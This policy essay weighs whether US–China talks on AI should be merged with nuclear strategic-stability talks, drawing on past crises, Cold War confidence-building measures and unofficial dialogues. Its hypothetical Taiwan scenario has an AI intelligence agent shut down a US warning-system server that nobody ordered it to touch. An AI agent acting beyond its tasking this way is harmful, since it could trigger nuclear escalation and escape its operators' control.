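A conventional strike on a warning satellite used for both nuclear and conventional operations could look like the start of a nuclear attack, a danger that Acton (2018) calls "misinterpreted warning". If AI software caused the damage, officials would have to understand the software, the satellite and the nuclear plans to see the danger. They are less likely to understand all three if each is discussed in a separate meeting.

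Two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published proposals on the overlap between AI and strategic stability in September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wanted to bar AI from attacking those systems on its own and proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Trade officials could not carry out either participant's proposals.

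Like some Americans, Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, has argued for a broad agenda. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War* (2021), he urged both countries to adopt verifiable confidence-building measures and seek a balance in cyberspace, AI and space.

Researchers disagree about how often trouble in one of these areas spreads to another. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an academic roundtable, finds contradictory assumptions about whether connected systems make rivals more careful or more likely to start a nuclear war by accident. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue that governments will rarely answer cyberattacks with physical force, partly because most do limited damage. If so, few AI-enabled intrusions would cause a nuclear crisis. An intrusion into a warning system could be an exception, because the victim would fear what might come next more than the damage already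 done.

Supporters of combining the talks also want military officers to attend, but putting nuclear weapons on the agenda would not guarantee that anyone who commands them came. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department already handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, while Washington has no equivalent office. Beijing could therefore easily staff a joint meeting, but with diplomats rather than officers. In the Track 1.5 nuclear talks, officers from China's missile force took years to start speaking.

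Adding AI to strategic stability talks might also give Beijing a reason to discuss stability without accepting limits on its arsenal. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that nuclear risk reduction could "piggyback" on international concern about AI. The 2024 pledge on human control did not require China to give up warheads or reveal anything about its forces. The two governments could go further without China giving up any of its 600 warheads, for instance by promising that AI will never order nuclear missiles out of their bases.

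Perry World House also answers the objection that AI changes too fast for agreements to last. Armed forces take years to work a new technology into their training and doctrine, so a rule about how they use AI would stay current longer than a rule about a particular model. This argument is more convincing for nuclear forces, which change slowly, than for cyber units, which can replace their software quickly.

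The approach would probably fail if Washington used AI to start talks on warhead numbers. Beijing refused official nuclear talks for years partly because it expected demands for details of its forces, and Trump still wants China to accept limits. Chinese officials would have little reason to attend a meeting on AI if they expected those demands to follow.

### The case for keeping them apart

Events in 2024 are the best evidence for separate channels. Beijing suspended nuclear talks in July, but the two governments agreed in August to continue cooperating on AI and made the human control pledge in November. If AI had been on the nuclear agenda, the suspension would probably have stopped the AI work too. But the pledge was about nuclear weapons, so this also suggests that the governments can discuss AI in nuclear command in meetings that aren't labeled nuclear talks.

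Most AI risks have nothing to do with either country's arsenal. Xiao Qian, in her article for Tsinghua CISS, would begin with one of these, misuse by non-state actors. Arms control officials know little about screening DNA orders or protecting a bank's software. Asia Society warns that an arms control framework may not work for rules on testing and releasing models, because companies have so much money at stake. It also finds that the American executive order of June 2026 treats the most capable models less like ordinary software and more like strategic technology, so AI and strategic issues may become less separate anyway.

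MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from government agencies to meet often and share research on assessing risks. They don't want the two sides to trade concessions in these meetings. If the same meeting covered both AI and strategic stability, a delegation might be tempted to withhold a useful testing method until it won a concession on missiles.

The two subjects also need different experts. Few people know both how AI models fail and how officers handle a missile warning. Kimmel found that AI safety specialists and former negotiators disagreed widely about what talks could achieve. This makes combined talks harder but does not rule them out, since governments have long brought physicists to arms control talks.

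Kimmel also thinks that China would rather race for nuclear parity than negotiate controls from "behind". This fits China's long reliance on secrecy to protect a smaller arsenal. He expects China to be similarly reluctant to negotiate over AI. If he is right, a separate AI channel would not overcome that reluctance, and Washington would have to ask for less in either channel.

### What happened to earlier channels

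Kimmel draws warnings for AI talks from five earlier failures. They are relevant to whether AI should be added to strategic stability talks or kept in a separate channel, though he does not use them to decide that question.

In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. Washington called it a mistake, but many Chinese did not believe this. Beijing postponed military contacts and arms control consultations. Trade negotiations also stopped, but they resumed in September and produced a deal in November on China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Both governments had reason to reopen the trade channel because they wanted that deal. This favours leaving AI with the trade negotiators, at least while both sides want something from the trade talks.

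A Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan island in April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days after their plane landed on the island. The two militaries already had a 1998 maritime agreement, but diplomats settled the standoff with a letter of regret. Once a crisis involves deaths and national pride, specialists probably cannot resolve it in any channel, so whoever runs the AI talks would need a quick way to reach political leaders.

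After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement as well as military talks. Climate change had no connection with Taiwan, so keeping AI separate would not guarantee that AI talks continued during a crisis. But climate talks resumed that November, while high-level military talks resumed only after the Woodside summit a year later, so a separate AI channel might reopen sooner.

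Chinese officials did not answer a US defence call during the 2023 spy balloon incident, and the same could happen under either arrangement. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, in an article cited by AsiaOne, explains that Chinese officials will not talk to Americans until their top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Combining the channels could lengthen the delay, because more departments would have to approve a reply. Duty officers would need advance permission to acknowledge a message and pass on basic facts.

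The 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets failed because it depended on judging the other side's intent. A promise not to use AI to disrupt nuclear command would have the same flaw, because an intruder who is only spying can look like one preparing an attack. A rule that no AI agent may enter certain networks for any purpose would be clearer. Cyber specialists and nuclear officers would have to write it together, which is an argument for combining at least part of the AI and strategic stability talks.

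Kimmel chose these cases as warnings, so they leave out channels that kept working. The cases suggest that Beijing may close almost any channel in a political crisis, whatever its subject, and that military channels are the slowest to reopen.

### Lonergan's case for modest expectations

Lonergan argued in November 2026 for judging the AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, by whether they reduce opacity and the risk of accidental escalation. Such measures require no bargain, so by this standard the governments do not need to link AI to nuclear weapons and can start with whichever subject is ready.

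Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance. *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (Borghard and Lonergan 2018), an earlier article she co-wrote as Erica Borghard, uses the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as its benchmark. The act's 35 signatories agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops within 250 kilometres of a border, and to exchange observers. Later agreements extended the notice to 42 days and lowered the threshold to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks.

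Such notices reassure a rival because the rival can check them. For example, NATO might announce that 30,000 soldiers will exercise in West Germany from 1 to 10 June. If Soviet satellites show about that many arriving and then leaving, Moscow has more reason to believe the next notice. If 60,000 arrive, or the soldiers stay after 10 June, Moscow gets an early warning that something is wrong.

Software offers nothing comparable to watch or count, a problem Kahl and Sullivan also raised. Borghard and Lonergan quote the cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin, who points out that "cyber forces can be deployed for attack with few visible indicators". Beijing could announce limits on what its military AI may do, but Washington could not confirm them by counting anything.

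The politics have also changed since the Cold War. The Dutch research institute HCSS (2021) rejects the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model for cyberspace because neither today's politics nor the way cyber operations work is comparable. The two navies had begun informal talks in 1966 and signed the agreement while relations were improving. CNAS (2021) also warns that today's competition differs from the Cold War, but still recommends confidence-building measures for military AI.

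A crisis line is easier to extend to AI because it does not depend on counting anything. Washington and Moscow created nuclear risk reduction centres in the late 1980s. In 2013 they adopted a plan, described in World Politics Review's *Building Confidence in the Cyber Domain*, to use the connection for cyber incidents as well. Barack Obama used it during the 2016 election campaign to tell Vladimir Putin that the laws of armed conflict applied to cyberspace. Borghard and Lonergan consider the effect uncertain, because Russian hackers got into a few state election systems and it is not known whether they did so before or after the message. The example still shows that a nuclear channel can be extended to a new technology without a treaty.

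Xiao Qian, replying to Sisson, wrote that any such measures on AI require the two countries to move beyond the "security dilemma", in which one side's precautions frighten the other. But the Helsinki signatories were still rivals in 1975, so governments can take small steps before they trust each other. Lonergan's standard is too easy to meet, because participants in almost any meeting can claim to have reduced opacity. Governments could set a stricter standard by recording how quickly each side answers a test message and whether its notices are accurate.

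### An intrusion during a Taiwan confrontation

Suppose China has begun a blockade exercise around Taiwan and American warships are approaching. Each side wants early warning of the other's plans, and Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021) points out that this makes cyber operations tempting. A Chinese intelligence unit sends an AI agent into an American network to learn which missile launches near the island American satellites can detect. The same satellites would detect a nuclear attack on the United States. While trying to gain more access, the agent shuts down a server, and American officers lose data from one ground station. Nobody in Beijing ordered the shutdown or knows about it yet.

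The officers cannot tell whether they are looking at a technical fault, a spy or the first step of an attack. The Diplomat's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) warns that decision-makers in that position may assume the worst.

In a joined channel, military officers trained in both AI and strategic stability answer the line. The American duty officer calls at 2:10, describes the outage and asks the PLA to stop any operation in that network. Her Chinese counterpart understands why a warning system matters and knows whom to wake. If the PLA finds the agent, it can say when it will shut the agent down, and the Americans can watch the intrusion stop.

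Details like these matter more than reassurance. Suppose the American officers see a 10 per cent chance that an attack has begun. If Beijing says only that nothing is wrong, they have little reason to change their estimate, because an attacker would say the same. An attacker would be less willing to identify its own software and switch it off. If it were only a fifth as likely to do so as a government with no plan to attack, then Beijing taking that step would lower the officers' estimate to about 2 per cent.

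The joined channel could still fail. To send that message, Beijing would have to admit during a crisis to spying on a nuclear warning system, and its leaders might take days to agree to that. They might also have suspended all military contacts when the American warships set out. Even a prompt reply could raise suspicion. During the Cold War, officials worried that confidence-building measures might hide preparations for a surprise attack.

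If trade officials run a separate AI channel, the American officers must first explain the problem to the Treasury. The Treasury then asks He Lifeng's staff whether a Chinese AI system has malfunctioned, but may be unable to name the warning system for fear of revealing a weakness. He's staff check with companies and the internet regulator and truthfully answer that nobody has reported an incident. The Americans could easily take this as an official denial. Meanwhile, a general on the defence telephone line might ask about Chinese missiles without knowing that an AI agent was involved.

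The separate channel's one advantage is that it is more likely to be open. Bessent and He know each other and have access to their presidents, so even a message that Beijing was still investigating might gain time. The joined channel would work better if someone answered it. The governments could therefore report any AI incident that affects warning or command networks directly over the military line and use the trade channel as a backup.

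### Separate groups under one political authority

Asia Society expects the two governments to spend at least a year or two building a layered arrangement. Technical bodies would compare how they evaluate models, national security and diplomatic officials would oversee those bodies, and a few confidence-building measures would cover risks that both sides already recognise. Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group with military and non-military subgroups. Kimmel would begin with a working group on one or two subjects and leave export controls in the existing economic channels.

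An earlier case offers some support for keeping issues in separate groups. In 2013, the two governments set up a working group on cyberspace within their wider security dialogue. Beijing suspended it in May 2014, after American prosecutors charged five PLA officers with hacking, but the annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue still went ahead that July. The suspensions of 2022 show that this protection is limited, because leaders can close several groups at once. The governments could at least agree to keep sending incident notices when meetings stop.

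Much depends on who leads the talks. A military group that reported to Bessent and He would have little authority, while arms control officials might neglect the biological and commercial questions. Each president's close security aides are better placed to oversee all the groups. Asia Society warns, however, that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can carry out the work.

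On the available evidence, this compromise is the best of the three arrangements, provided that one small group deals with AI in nuclear command and warning systems. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavski, 2025) finds that no dedicated framework for this subject exists. It calls on governments to go beyond keeping a human involved and discuss how much control that person needs and which nuclear systems should exclude AI. The group could start with these questions without asking how many warheads China has.

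### What unofficial dialogues could do

If the governments added AI to strategic stability talks, officials would need material that both sides could discuss without revealing secrets. Unofficial experts have already produced some. In *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021) used unclassified information to study cyber threats to nuclear command. The Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies worked on the study for three years, and Carnegie lists a former researcher at the PLA's National Defense University among the contributors. According to the South China Morning Post, the team concluded that both countries underestimated the danger and had no effective way to manage it. Five years later, the governments agreed on an incident channel for AI, but they have announced nothing similar for cyberattacks on nuclear command.

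If the official channels stayed separate, unofficial dialogues would be among the few places where AI and nuclear specialists from both countries could work together. Their work would matter more but be harder to pass on, because the Americans would have to brief the Treasury on AI and the Pentagon on warning systems, and hope that the two departments shared what they learned. Under the compromise, experts could send each working group a paper on its own subject and use joint exercises to look for problems that neither group would cover alone.

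Such exercises can expose mistakes neither side would notice alone. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes an unofficial crisis simulation he helped organise in the 2010s with American military funding. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting to reassure the Chinese team. The Chinese team was alarmed because it thought the carrier could now attack from a safer position. In an AI crisis, a country that disconnected its military networks to contain a faulty agent might similarly appear to be preparing for war.

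Unofficial dialogues can also continue when official ones stop. The nuclear security dialogue that NTI helps run met in Beijing in July 2026 while official channels on the subject were closed. Participants discussed the danger of AI-driven cyberattacks, and both delegations insisted that nuclear facilities should be off limits to military strikes.

None of these experts could deliver the urgent message in the Taiwan example. A professor who telephoned a Chinese colleague at 2:10 a.m. could not speak for the Pentagon, and the colleague could not order the PLA to shut down its agent. But the experts could have drafted a standard message beforehand, with spaces for the affected network, the time of the intrusion and the requested action, and tested whether officers on both sides understood it the same way.
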